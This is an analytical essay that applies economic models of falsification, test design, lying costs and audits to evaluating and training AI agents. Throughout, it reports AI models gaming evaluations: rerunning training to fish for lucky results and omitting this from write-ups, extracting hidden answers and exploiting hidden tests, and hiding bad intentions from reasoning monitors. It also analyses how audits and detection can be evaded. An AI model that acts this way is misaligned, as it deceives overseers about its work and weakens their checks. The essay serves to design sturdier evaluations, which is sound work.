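This suggests a way to score coding agents. An honest admission of failure corresponds to A, a pass on visible tests that the agent could have hard-coded to B, and a pass on well-protected held-out tests to C. The developer would reward the admission as much as the visible pass and give extra reward only for passing the held-out tests. This would be harsh on an agent whose honest work happened to earn only a B, and a risk-averse agent would want compensation for that risk. The scheme also depends on C being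 hard to fake. Clausen points out that if the agent could counterfeit every signal perfectly and at no cost, no contract would induce any effort.

### When faking costs extra

A small example shows what cheap falsification does to a score. Let the true outcome equal the agent's effort e, and let the score be y = e + m. Effort costs the agent e²/2, falsification costs it γm²/2, and the reward rises by β for each unit of y. The agent therefore maximises

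β(e + m) − e²/2 − γm²/2,

which it does by choosing e = β and m = β/γ. A steeper reward produces more work and more faking.

As in the earlier models, a fixed payment compensates the agent for its costs, so the principal cares about the value of the work minus both costs, or β − β²/2 − β²/(2γ). This is largest when

β = γ / (1 + γ).

| γ | Best slope β | Effort e | Falsification m | Score y | Joint gain |
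|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification impossible | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

As γ falls from 4 to 0.1, effort falls from 0.8 to 0.09, but the score stays at 1. An evaluator who watched only the score would miss this decline. The row for γ = 1 repeats Baker's case from the previous section, with falsification as the second activity.

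The score stays constant because the principal lowers the slope as γ falls. This also reduces effort, so a steady score can conceal a collapse in effort. If she left the slope at 0.8 while γ fell from 4 to 0.1, the score would rise to 8.8 even though effort stayed at 0.8, and the faking would cost far more than the work was worth.

If the principal knew γ, she could subtract β/γ from the score and recover the true outcome. But γ may differ between agents. *Score-based mechanisms* lets the cost of showing a false score depend on the agent's private characteristics, such as its skill at gaming or its discomfort with lying. Suppose two models face a slope β of 0.8 and do the same work, but one has a γ of 4 and the other a γ of 1. They score 1.0 and 1.6, so a leaderboard would rank them by their willingness or ability to fake.

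The principal may also be able to change γ. Casamatta (2011) credits Slemrod and Kopczuk with the point that when people respond to a high tax rate mainly by avoiding the tax, the government may do better to close the loopholes than to cut the rate. In the example, raising γ from 1 to 4 increases the joint gain from 0.25 to 0.40, so better-protected tests would be worth up to 0.15.

### When faking uses up the budget for work

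Training differs from this example in two ways. The reward is free to the developer, who doesn't have to compensate the model for its effort or faking. The costs of effort and faking also may not be separate, because the agent often has a fixed budget of time, tokens or computation, and whatever it spends on one is unavailable for the other.

Let the budget be B, and let the agent spend e on real work and f on faking, so that e + f = B. The true outcome is 2√e and the score is

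y = 2√e + 2κ√f,

where κ measures how effective faking is. The amount falsified, m, is now 2κ√f. The agent spends its budget best when a little more of it would add equally to the score in either use, which means that 1/√e = κ/√f. It follows that

e = B / (1 + κ²) and y = 2√(B(1 + κ²)).

Neither formula contains the slope β, so multiplying the reward by ten or by a tenth doesn't change the best division of the budget. The results below are for B = 1.

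| κ | Spent on work | Spent on faking | True outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 4.47 |

The score now rises as the work gets worse. A larger computation budget does not change the ratio of real work to falsification if κ stays the same. An agent with four times the computation does four times as much of both.

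Weakening the incentive, the standard remedy in economics, therefore has no effect here unless the agent cares about something besides the score. If it puts some weight on the true outcome, as in Wang and Huang's model, it behaves as if κ were λκ, where λ is the weight on the score. With κ = 2 and λ = 0.5, it spends half its budget on work instead of a fifth. The size of the reward would matter again if the agent were trained to be averse to lying. An agent that lost D for each falsified unit would stay honest as long as β was no greater than D, which is the same slope constraint as before.

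### Observing the falsified amount

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published an experiment that resembles the fixed-budget example (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a new way to train language models. It compared their work with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

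Neither model came close, and as they struggled, both used some of their computing time on nearly identical repeats of the same training run. Results vary by chance from run to run, so an agent that repeats a useless method often enough will eventually get a good-looking result. The transcripts show that both models recognised that this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's left them out.

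In the model's notation, y is the improvement a reader would infer from the write-up, x is the improvement that remains once the researchers exclude the repeats, and m is the difference. The computing time spent on the repeats is f. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, so all of its claimed improvement was m.

On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye reduced the figure to 15% by counting only the legitimate part and allowing for the method slowing training. The 20-point difference is not a direct measure of m because some of it reflects the slower training.

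The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were, though Owen and Bye say this was by omission rather than direct untruth. They are unsure whether the models were cheating deliberately, confused or just incoherent. The value of m is the same in each case, but its cost to the agent may differ, because an aversion to lying will not restrain an agent that doesn't realise it is misleading anyone.

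Cheating can greatly inflate a model's measured performance. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. Its estimated time horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

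Subtracting one figure from the other would not give m either, because an agent that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. Marking the attempt as a failure would then understate x. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

Even if we measured m perfectly, we would not know what it cost the agent. No one appears to have published a falsification cost curve for any AI system, showing what the agent gives up for each further unit of m. We can calculate part of this curve for repeated training runs. If the results vary normally with standard deviation σ, the best of 2 runs is expected to exceed the mean by 0.56σ, the best of 10 by 1.54σ and the best of 100 by 2.51σ. This cost is steeply convex, because the first extra run adds 0.56σ while going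 from 1.54σ to 2.51σ takes 90 more. The cost of copying from an answer file is much closer to the fixed cost discussed earlier, so a single value of γ is unlikely to describe even one model.

These calculations give the computing time that faking takes, but a developer would still have to find out how strongly the agent responds to it. She could use tasks whose true outcomes she knows, vary the slope of the reward, β, and record m. If the quadratic example is right, doubling β doubles m, and the ratio β/m gives γ. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* uses a measure of this general kind, called elasticity. If the fixed-budget example is closer to the truth, changing β would not affect m, because the agent would already be using its whole budget in pursuit of reward. An agent indifferent to reward would also show no response. To distinguish the two cases, the developer would have to make faking harder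 and see whether the agent shifted its effort back to the task.

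## Tests whose inputs can be faked

In the models so far, the principal could raise the reward a little for each extra point of y. Many tests instead lead to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a regulator lets a manufacturer sell a car or whether a developer releases an AI system. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) worked out the best test for such decisions when the agent can fake the test's inputs and nobody can pay him to be honest.

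Their main example is vehicle emissions. Some manufacturers fitted cars with "defeat devices", which cut emissions during official tests but not on the road.

In the model, a designer chooses a test and commits to it, an agent wants approval whatever the truth is, and a receiver sees the result and approves or rejects. In the emissions case, the manufacturer is the agent and the American environmental regulator is both designer and receiver. The true state s is the margin by which a car beats the emissions limit, so a car complies if s is zero or more. The receiver gains s by approving and nothing by rejecting. The manufacturer gains 1 from approval. It can pass state s off as state t at a cost of γc(t|s), where c grows with the distance between s and t. In the notation used so far, s is x and t is y. For now, the receiver cannot tell how much the manufacturer has faked.

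### A standard above the requirement

Suppose s is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and faking costs γ|t − s|. If the receiver knew the truth, she would approve the compliant half of the cars. These are worth 0.5 on average, so her first-best value is 0.25 per car tested.

If γ is 2 and the regulator approves every car that shows 0 or more, a manufacturer whose car is at −0.4 will pay 0.8 to show 0 and gain approval worth 1. Every car down to −0.5 gains approval this way, and the receiver's value falls to about 0.19.

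If she raises the standard to 0.5, a car at −0.1 is 0.6 short. Faking that distance would cost 1.2, so its manufacturer gives up. A car at 0.1 can reach the standard at a cost of 0.8, so its manufacturer cheats and passes. All the compliant cars pass and all the others fail, which brings the value back to 0.25.

Perez-Richet and Skreta call this cheating by compliant agents productive falsification, because it corrects for a standard that is too high. At the best standard, ŝ, faking costs an agent exactly at the true requirement as much as approval is worth, so γc(ŝ|0) = 1. In the example, ŝ = 1/γ. They also prove that the best test must induce such falsification, since approving honest compliant agents would let noncompliant ones imitate a state closer to their own.

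When γ is 1, the standard is 1, and this leads compliant manufacturers to spend, on average, half of what approval is worth to them on faking results that were already good enough.

### Approving some bad cases on purpose

If γ is below 1, even the highest possible standard is too low. With γ at 0.75, making a car at −0.2 look like a car at 1 costs the manufacturer 0.9, which is less than approval is worth.

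The designer then keeps the standard at the top of the range and gives each state below it a chance of approval just large enough to make faking pointless. An agent who shows state s gets approval with probability

p − γc(ŝ|s), or zero if that is negative,

where p is the probability of approval at the standard. Here p is 1, so a car at −0.2 has a 10% chance if its manufacturer is honest. Faking would make approval certain but cost 0.9, which leaves the same 0.1.

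Compliant agents face the same tie. A car at 0.4 has a 55% chance of approval if shown honestly, or its manufacturer can pay 0.45 to fake the result and be sure of approval. The test works if compliant agents break the tie by faking and noncompliant ones by staying honest. The designer can encourage these choices with little loss by making honest results slightly less rewarding for compliant states and slightly more rewarding for noncompliant ones.

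The receiver's value is 0.25 minus the harm done by bad approvals. When γ is between 1/2 and 1, the only noncompliant cars with any chance of approval are those above 1 − 1/γ. Multiplying each such car's chance by the harm it does, and adding these up over the range, gives a total harm of (1 − γ)³/(12γ²). When γ is below 1/2, every car has some chance of approval, and the receiver's value is 5γ/12.

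| γ | Standard | Compliant cars approved | Noncompliant cars approved | Receiver's value | Value without random approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 100% | 4% | 0.248 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 25% | 0.208 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 100% | 63% | 0.104 | 0 |
| 0 | any | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the value of the best test that approves every car that appears to meet the standard and rejects all others. At γ = 0.5 this kind of test is useless, because every manufacturer can afford to fake a perfect car. Approving a quarter of the noncompliant cars, chosen at random with better odds for those closer to the standard, recovers most of the first-best value.

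At γ = 0.25 the designer can also halve p, which cuts approvals to 50% of compliant cars and about 13% of noncompliant ones but leaves the receiver's value at 0.104. According to Perez-Richet and Skreta's supplement, the designer has this freedom only when the average state is exactly zero.

If the average state is negative and the cost of faking is low, the receiver does strictly better by rejecting some good cases. In one example, states run from −3 to 2, the cost of covering a distance d is d/(1 + d), and the best test approves compliant agents only 80% of the time. Raising that rate slightly would increase the chance of approval equally for all agents between −2 and 2. Those states average zero, so the receiver would gain nothing from approving them more often. The higher rate would also let in some agents below −2, whom the test had kept out entirely.

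### What this test needs

The random approvals work only if the receiver does not see the underlying score. She follows a recommendation to approve because approved cars are good on average. If she saw that a particular car had scored −0.2, she would reject it, and its manufacturer would then have a strong reason to fake. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that if the test reports only "approve" or "reject", the designer would gain nothing from also being able to bind the receiver's decision. AI developers usually see the scores and transcripts behind a recommendation, so they would also need to commit to following it.

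The theorem also assumes that a larger lie always costs more than a smaller one, but no more than two smaller lies that add up to it. The nearly fixed cost of copying from an answer file violates the first condition, so raising the standard would not help separate good agents from bad. The quadratic cost γm²/2 violates the second, because splitting a lie into two equal parts halves the total cost.

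### When the receiver can see the cheating

When faking is free, the receiver can learn from a test only if she can detect faking, because otherwise every agent will present whatever gives it the best odds of a good result. Perez-Richet and Skreta suppose that she can observe how often the agent passes off bad cases as good, but not which individual results it faked.

If the receiver could commit to rejecting everything whenever she saw any cheating, she would get her first-best outcome. Without that commitment, she will still approve any result that is good enough after she discounts it for cheating. The designer can exploit this by adding a grade that is only just good enough for approval, so that any cheating stops it from earning approval.

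Suppose a system is worth 1 if good and −1 if bad, 30% of systems are good, and making a bad system look good costs nothing. The designer uses three grades with these probabilities:

| True quality | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Bad | 6/7 | 1/7 | 0 |

If nobody cheats, 10% of all systems are good and get a middle grade, and another 10% are bad and get one. Systems with a middle grade are therefore worth zero to the receiver on average, and she is just willing to approve them. If the agent passes off any bad systems as good, more than half of the systems with a middle grade are bad, so the receiver rejects them all and the agent loses approval for 20% of systems.

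In return, some bad systems now get high grades. But if the agent fakes more than 3/7 of the bad systems, high grades also become worthless. Faking exactly 3/7 gains it approvals for 0.7 × 3/7 × 2/3 = 20% of systems, which only makes up for the approvals it lost. The agent therefore can't do better than being honest, and the receiver's payoff is 0.2, compared with 0.3 if she knew the truth and zero if the cheating were invisible.

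The best test has a continuous range of passing grades, which lose their value one after another as cheating increases. If the agent fakes 20% of the bad systems, the receiver stops approving grades that would have been worth less than 0.2 under honest testing. At 30% she rejects every grade below 0.4, and at 43% she rejects them all. Perez-Richet and Skreta calculate that three grades are enough to achieve at least 80% of the best test's value.

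Perez-Richet and Skreta suggest that a testing agency could publish the amount of falsification it detects alongside each result, or discount the result accordingly. METR did something close to this when it gave separate time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it counted cheating. An evaluator with logs from thousands of runs might well be able to estimate the cheating rate, even without determining whether each run involved cheating. But the model assumes that the evaluator observes the rate perfectly and that agents falsify only to appear better than they are. Perez-Richet and Skreta expect the method to work even when detection is imperfect, but they did not model that case.

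### Inflated claims that remain readable

Often there is no designed test, only a report by the agent, and the reader knows that the agent wants to look good. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) showed that when lying is costly, such reports are exaggerated but partly informative.

In his worked example, a sender knows a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and claims that it is r. The receiver wants to estimate t correctly. The sender wants her estimate to be too high by b, and also pays k(r − t)² for the lie. If each value of t leads to a different claim, the receiver can work backwards from the claim to the truth. The sender must then gain nothing by pretending to be slightly better than he is. Being taken for a slightly better type gains him 2b per unit, while the larger claim this requires costs him 2k(r − t) for each unit of r. These balance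 when

r′(t) = b / (k(r − t)).

With b = 0.25 and k = 1, a sender whose true value is 0.30 claims about 0.52. The receiver knows this and reads 0.52 as 0.30. The lie doesn't deceive the receiver, but the sender still has to tell it, because the receiver would read an honest claim of 0.30 as a much lower value.

The exaggeration eventually reaches the top of the scale. In this case, everyone above about 0.66 claims to be a 1, so the receiver can only assume the group's average, 0.83. This crowding at the top starts at 0.28 when k is 0.25 and at 0.90 when k is 4. Kartik proves that some crowding remains however large k is, at least when telling the truth carries the smallest penalty and higher types make higher claims.

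Suppose a coding agent rates the quality of its own work. If Kartik's model applies, a developer could learn a good deal from mediocre ratings by discounting them, but little from top ratings, which are the most likely to lead to release. Training the agent not to exaggerate would raise k, its aversion to lying, and make more of the scale informative. The developer would still need to know both k and b, the agent's bias toward high ratings, to apply the right discount.

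Credulous receivers can have a similar effect to lying costs. If there is a chance q that the receiver takes the claim literally, the sender risks pushing her estimate higher than even he wants. Kartik shows that this is equivalent to a lying cost with k = q/(1 − q), although the claim with the lowest lying cost may then be an exaggeration.

### When skill at gaming varies

In Kartik's model, the receiver can correct for the sender's exaggeration because she knows how costly lying is to the sender. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies agents who differ both in what they would do without an incentive and in their ability to game the measure. Frankel and Kartik found that higher stakes make an agent's behaviour more informative about gaming ability and less informative about what the agent would do without an incentive.

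In the quadratic example of the previous section, an agent falsified by β/γ. If we write g for 1/γ, the agent's skill at gaming, the score becomes

y = x + βg.

The evaluator can subtract the faked part only if she knows g. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, likewise distinguishes a population whose members are equally able to distort from one whose members differ in that ability. If x and g are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and β is 1, half of the variance in scores comes from gaming. Tripling the stakes would raise that share to nine-tenths.

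The companion paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), is about how much weight an evaluator should give to such a score. She estimates x by multiplying the score by β and adding a constant, and agents game the score more as β rises. With the best constant, and again assuming variances of 1 and no correlation, her average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴.

| How she chooses the weight | β | Average squared error |
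|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Assumes nobody will game it | 1 | 1.00 |
| Keeps re-estimating until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

An evaluator who fits her rule to data from before anyone had a reason to cheat would do no better than one who ignored the scores. Re-estimating the rule on new data removes most of the error. Committing to a lower weight removes a little more, because it discourages gaming and so makes the scores more accurate. That commitment is hard to keep because, once agents have responded to a weight of 0.59, the scores are accurate enough to justify a weight of 0.74.

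*Stakes and Signals* provides evidence against the prediction that higher stakes make scores less informative. It compares similar Brazilian students who took the same exam either as an assessment of their schools or for admission to top universities. The score gap between rich and poor students was wider when the stakes were high, which is consistent with richer students preparing for the test. Yet the high-stakes scores were better at predicting how students would do in college. Test preparation may reflect or build abilities that help at university, and Frankel and Kartik note that their advice can reverse if the evaluator cares enough about gaming ability.

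For AI systems, then, the significance of an exploit depends on what the evaluator is trying to learn. A model that breaks into its test environment to find the answers has shown skill at hacking, so an evaluator assessing dangerous capabilities should count the exploit as evidence. The exploit is much weaker evidence that the model can do the assigned task honestly, or that anyone should trust it with more access.

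### Deciding whether to release an AI system

Perez-Richet and Skreta's model fits release decisions fairly well. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) proposes a simple game in which an evaluator tests one copy of a possibly misaligned AI and then decides whether to let a second copy act in the world. If she does not deploy the second copy, she and the AI both get 0. If she does, she gets 1 or −1 depending on what it does.

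The agent could also be the company, with a regulator as the receiver. Car manufacturers do most emissions testing at their own facilities, and the regulator audits their data. AI companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) likewise evaluate their own models. They agree to judge whether a model's risks are acceptable using a safety margin, which must allow for tests that fail to bring out its full abilities and for safeguards that someone might circumvent.

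A safety margin is a standard set above the true requirement. It can keep out bad systems that would have faked their way past a lower standard, but only if the extra distance is costly to fake. It also rejects good systems that don't cheat. With γ at 2 and a fixed cut-off of 0.5, an evaluator would reject half of the compliant systems if none of them cheated. The rule would therefore favour good models that game tests over good models that don't, which works against developers' efforts to build models that don't game tests. A developer who also used the result as a training signal would be teaching her model to falsify. However, quality is fixed in the formal model, whereas a company whose system narrowly misses the standard may be able to improve the system. The Code requires further safeguards and a new assessment before the company can proceed.

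Repeated assessment is a serious problem for random approval. A bad system with a 10% chance of approval on each attempt has a 65% chance of being approved at least once in ten attempts. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to give each system a single draw and decide when a slightly retrained version counts as a new system.

The more basic objection is that the calculations above assume a bad approval does no more harm than a good one does good. Suppose instead that approving a system in a negative state s does L times as much harm as before, while the cost of faking stays the same. The theorem still applies, and if γ is 0.5, the best test approves compliant systems with probability 0.5(1 + 1/√L) and never approves systems with states below −1/√L.

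| L | Good systems approved | Bad systems approved | Value of the best test | Value with no bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 0.208 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 66% | 2.5% | 0.151 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 55% | 0.25% | 0.133 | 0.125 |

As failures become more harmful, the best test approves fewer bad systems and rejects more good ones. The last column is for a test that approves a system with a perfect result with probability one half and rejects all others, so faking isn't worthwhile for any bad system and none are approved. With this test, the evaluator loses 40% of the achievable value when L is 1, but only 6% when L is 100. She would lose far more by using the best test for L = 1 when L is really 100, which would give her a value of about −3.9.

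These averages also assume that she can tolerate a failure and keep testing. A regulator who approves thousands of cars can accept a known number of bad ones. But if a single release could do irreversible harm, approving even 0.25% of bad systems may be unacceptable. The Code does not allow a company to proceed with a model whose risks it has judged unacceptable.

A limited release could replace the lottery in less dangerous cases. If benefits and harms grow in proportion to use, giving a borderline system to a tenth of the users has the same expected value in the model as approving it with a probability of one tenth. The Code lists restricting access to vetted users as a possible safeguard. But a system that needs only one opportunity to cause a disaster may do just as much harm with a tenth of the users.

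Making the test harder to fake avoids this trade-off. If the evaluator could raise γ from 0.5 to 1, she could approve every good system and no bad ones. This would give her a value of 0.25 for any L, twice what she gets by refusing all bad systems at γ = 0.5. Good systems would still need some faking to reach the standard.

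## Audits and penalties

An evaluator who doubts a report can often pay to verify it, for example by having an expert read the code line by line or by rerunning the work on a clean machine. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) worked out which reports to check when checking is expensive but never wrong.

### Checking the claims that pay

The earlier borrower can hide grain for free, and his harvest is equally likely to be 10, 20 or 30 sacks. Without checks or collateral, the lender can collect at most 10. If she can have the harvest counted at a cost of 3 sacks, she can ask for 18, and whenever the borrower says he can't pay that much, count the harvest and take all of it. On average, she collects 15.3 sacks, spends 1 on counting and keeps 14.3.

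This is an ordinary debt contract, with the count playing the role of bankruptcy proceedings. Townsend showed that, under his assumptions, the best contract has this form if each report either always triggers a check or never does. The borrower must owe the same payment after every unchecked report, because otherwise he would make whichever one let him pay least. He must owe less after a report that triggers a check, or he would never make it. The checks fall on the worst outcomes, where relief is worth most to a risk-averse borrower. Insurance with a deductible has the same structure, since the policyholder bears small losses and the insurer inspects only the larger ones.

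A coding agent usually gains by reporting success, unlike a borrower, who gains by reporting a bad harvest. Audits should therefore check the agent's reports of success. Its reports of failure don't need checking as long as it gains nothing from them.

### Why random checks cost less

Under the debt contract, a borrower with 20 sacks keeps 2 if he pays and nothing if he lies, so the threat is stronger than it needs to be. Suppose the lender counts only a share p of the harvests that borrowers report as bad, takes everything if she catches a lie, and accepts 10 sacks from each borrower she doesn't check. A risk-neutral borrower with 20 sacks who claims to have 10 then keeps 10(1 − p) on average, so p = 0.8 is enough to keep him honest. A borrower with 30 sacks has more to lose, so p = 0.4 is enough for him. If a liar also forfeited tools worth 10 sacks, p = 0.4 would be enough for both.

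Townsend used a two-outcome example to show that checking at random can work better than checking with certainty, and called this "a major criticism of the deterministic scheme". If being left with nothing is infinitely bad for the agent, the principal can make checks as rare as she likes, but she can't drop them altogether. Both sides also have to trust the random draw that decides whether to check, so Townsend imagines an urn that both know to produce the agreed odds. A random number generator in a training pipeline would serve the same purpose.

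Mookherjee and Png (1989) found that random audits are optimal in very general circumstances, and that the principal should reward taxpayers whom an audit shows to be honest. Giving the reward only after an audit keeps it from going to liars who escape auditing. A developer could likewise hold back part of the reward for a claimed success until an audit confirms the success.

### How many cases to audit

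The borrower's choice is one case of a general condition. Let an agent gain G from a lie that goes undetected and lose F from one that the principal detects, with honesty worth zero. The principal audits a share p of cases, and an audit of a lie detects it with probability q. Lying is then worth (1 − pq)G − pqF on average, which is no better than honesty if

p ≥ G / (q(G + F)).

For the borrower with 20 sacks, G is 8, F is 2 and q is 1, which gives 0.8 again. The table shows the share of cases to audit when G is 1.

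| Chance that an audit detects a lie, q | Penalty F = 9 | Penalty F = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.05 | impossible | 20% |

With a penalty of 9 and q at 0.05, the formula gives a required audit rate of 200%, so even an evaluator who audited every case could not deter the lie.

The last column illustrates an argument the economist Gary Becker made in 1968. As *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* recounts it, a regulator who finds detection expensive should set fines as high as possible and check less often, since risk-neutral offenders will comply just as well.

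*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) applies the deterrence condition to an AI agent that submits proposals with supporting reasoning, and adds the cost of preparing each report. The printed condition swaps the two costs, but the correct version follows from the paper's payoffs. If a false report costs the agent C more to prepare than an honest one, the numerator becomes G − C. With q at 0.2 and a penalty of 9, raising C from 0 to 0.5 reduces the share of cases that must be audited from 50% to 25%. Auditing and raising the cost of falsification are therefore substitutes.

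### When the agent can lower the chance of detection

The principal chooses p and, within limits, F. But q depends partly on how well the agent conceals what it did, so q is likely to fall as agents become more capable. The audit may also rely on logs and other evidence that the agent has shaped, whereas a tax inspector can ask a bank for its records. The principal can raise q by keeping records where the agent can't edit them, or by having other agents check its report. It is hard for her to know how much this raises q. She can plant known faults and count how many her auditors find, but this measures q only for similar faults.

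Suppose an agent can spend 0.3 to cut q from 1 to 0.05. With audits of 10% of cases and a penalty of 9, an unconcealed lie is worth zero, but a concealed one is worth 1 − 0.05 − 0.3 = 0.65. Becker's remedy of auditing 1% of cases with a penalty of 99 still leaves the concealed lie worth 0.65. To deter it while auditing 10% of cases, the principal would have to raise the penalty from 9 to 139.

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, found that the highest possible fines are not necessarily best when offenders can reduce their chance of being caught, because that effort is itself a cost. High penalties also fall on the innocent. If an audit wrongly accuses an honest agent with probability f, honesty is worth −pfF, and the condition becomes

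p(q(G + F) − fF) ≥ G.

If f is as high as q, the terms in F cancel, and no penalty is large enough.

*Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities* (Wang, de Véricourt and Sun, 2024) studies an agent who privately discovers a problem and can pay to make audits less effective. One example is Volkswagen, which developed a defeat device for an engine it knew would break emissions law.

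Suppose evasion always works and costs the agent k. However large the fine for hiding the problem, the agent will never pay more than k to disclose it, so the principal has to pay the rest of the repair bill. In the best policy, the agent's share of that bill starts low and rises over time. Once it reaches k, the principal waits for a random period and then audits. If she finds nothing, she resets the share and starts again. These audits never catch an agent who evades them, but without them the agent could hide the problem for free.

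If evasion is imperfect and costly enough, and the agent can't afford the repair, a fixed audit schedule is best. Wang and colleagues also found numerically that as evasion becomes less effective, the best audit frequency first rises and then falls.

For AI developers, the upper limit of k matters more than the timetable. If an agent can easily hide a failed task, any substantial penalty for admitting the failure will encourage the agent to hide it. Clausen's model of counterfeit signals led to similar advice, which was to reward an honest admission as much as a pass the agent could have faked.

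An agent may also escape a check by producing nothing that the checker can read. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, considers an insurer that charges a company a toll for each risky action its AI agent takes. If the agent's command is badly formatted, the software rejects it before calculating a toll. A contract that counts this as a safe outcome rewards unreliable models whenever the toll avoided exceeds the value of a working command plus the cost of the failure. In one experiment, the model Kimi-K2.5 had an invalid-command rate of about 36%, the highest of any model tested. Chen proposes a fee for each invalid command and proves that a fee at least as large as the average toll removes the incentive. An evaluator can apply the same principle by not treating missing logs as clean.

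### What counts as a penalty

For an AI system in training, a penalty is a low reward, which makes the model less likely to repeat what it did. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* that a model has an incentive for some behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. After release, a developer can discard the agent's work, withdraw its permissions, monitor it more closely or replace it. These measures may limit the damage, but they deter the agent only if the prospect of them changes what it does. The penalty can also fall on the company that runs the agent, as in Chen's contracts, which gives the company a reason to choose a better model.

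A model can avoid a penalty that depends on detection by behaving well or by escaping detection, and training may reinforce either. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising a model when a monitor detects bad intentions in its reasoning can teach the model to hide those intentions while it continues to misbehave. In the notation above, the penalty lowers q. A developer who keeps a monitor's verdicts out of the training reward gives up some deterrence but avoids training the model directly to evade that monitor.

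### Giving the auditor a reason to audit

If the lender audits often enough to keep every borrower honest, each audit only confirms what the borrower reported. Once a report has arrived, the lender would rather save the 3 sacks an audit costs, and a borrower who expects her to skip it will lie. Random audits therefore work only if the principal commits to them in advance, even though she never has to punish anyone.

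Khalil's *Auditing Without Commitment* (1997) found that if the principal cannot commit to audits, some noncompliance remains and she audits more often than she would with commitment. The audits are worth their cost only if they catch some liars.

Agarwal and colleagues apply this logic to an AI system that answers questions and a second one that decides whether to audit the answers. Suppose the auditor gains 1 for catching a bad answer, pays 0.1 for each audit and loses a further 0.2 if the answer was good. It is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when the share of good answers is

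(1 − 0.1) / (1 + 0.2) = 75%.

The first system is indifferent between good and bad answers when the audit rate is G/(G + F), or 10% with G = 1 and F = 9. In equilibrium the auditor must also be indifferent, so a quarter of the answers are bad. Raising the penalty from 9 to 99 would cut the audit rate to 1% but leave the share of bad answers unchanged, because the rarer audits would exactly offset the higher penalty. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 1 to 10 would increase the share of good answers from 75% to 97%.

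Agarwal and colleagues note that training does not generally settle at this equilibrium, so they use a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards of both systems as they learn. In experiments with a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, the controller reduced false answers to programming problems by up to 52% compared with the best alternatives they tested. Programming benchmarks come with tests that show which answers are right, so the result provides little evidence about how the method would work with an auditor that cannot recognise a bad answer.

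*Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government that cannot commit to audits does as well as one that can if it delegates audit policy to a manager whose pay depends only on publicly observable totals. An AI developer could similarly hire outside auditors on terms that don't depend on whether she likes their findings.

Another way is to leave the auditor something to collect. In Lacker (1989), *Limited Commitment and Costly Enforcement*, the lender sees the payment and then decides whether to go to court, at a cost. The best contracts are still debt contracts if neither side randomises, but keeping the borrower honest is harder. The lender will go to court only if she can recover the cost, so the borrower she audits has to pay for the audit. Mookherjee and Png recommend the reverse, a reward for honesty.

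### Auditing many agents at once

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) consider a principal who audits a large population, such as applicants for state benefits. She commits to an audit rate for each possible claim. An audit always exposes a false claim, and the fine is at least as large as the payment. When more than one pattern of behaviour fits the agents' incentives, Das and colleagues assume that the agents settle on the one that is worst for the principal.

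In one example, half the agents deserve a payment of 1 and half deserve 2. The fine for falsely claiming 2 is 4, and an audit costs 1. If claims of 2 are audited with probability p, an agent who deserves 1 expects 2 − 4p from lying and gets 1 from honesty, so lying stops being profitable at an audit rate of 25%. At exactly 25%, these agents are indifferent, and in the worst case they all claim 2, which leaves the principal with 0.25. Just above 25%, they are all honest, and she gets almost 1.875. No audit rate is optimal, because she can always do better by lowering a rate above 25% a little closer to 25%.

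The usual assumption that agents break ties in the principal's favour would hide this abrupt change. A developer who has only estimates of G, F and q should therefore stay well above the calculated threshold.

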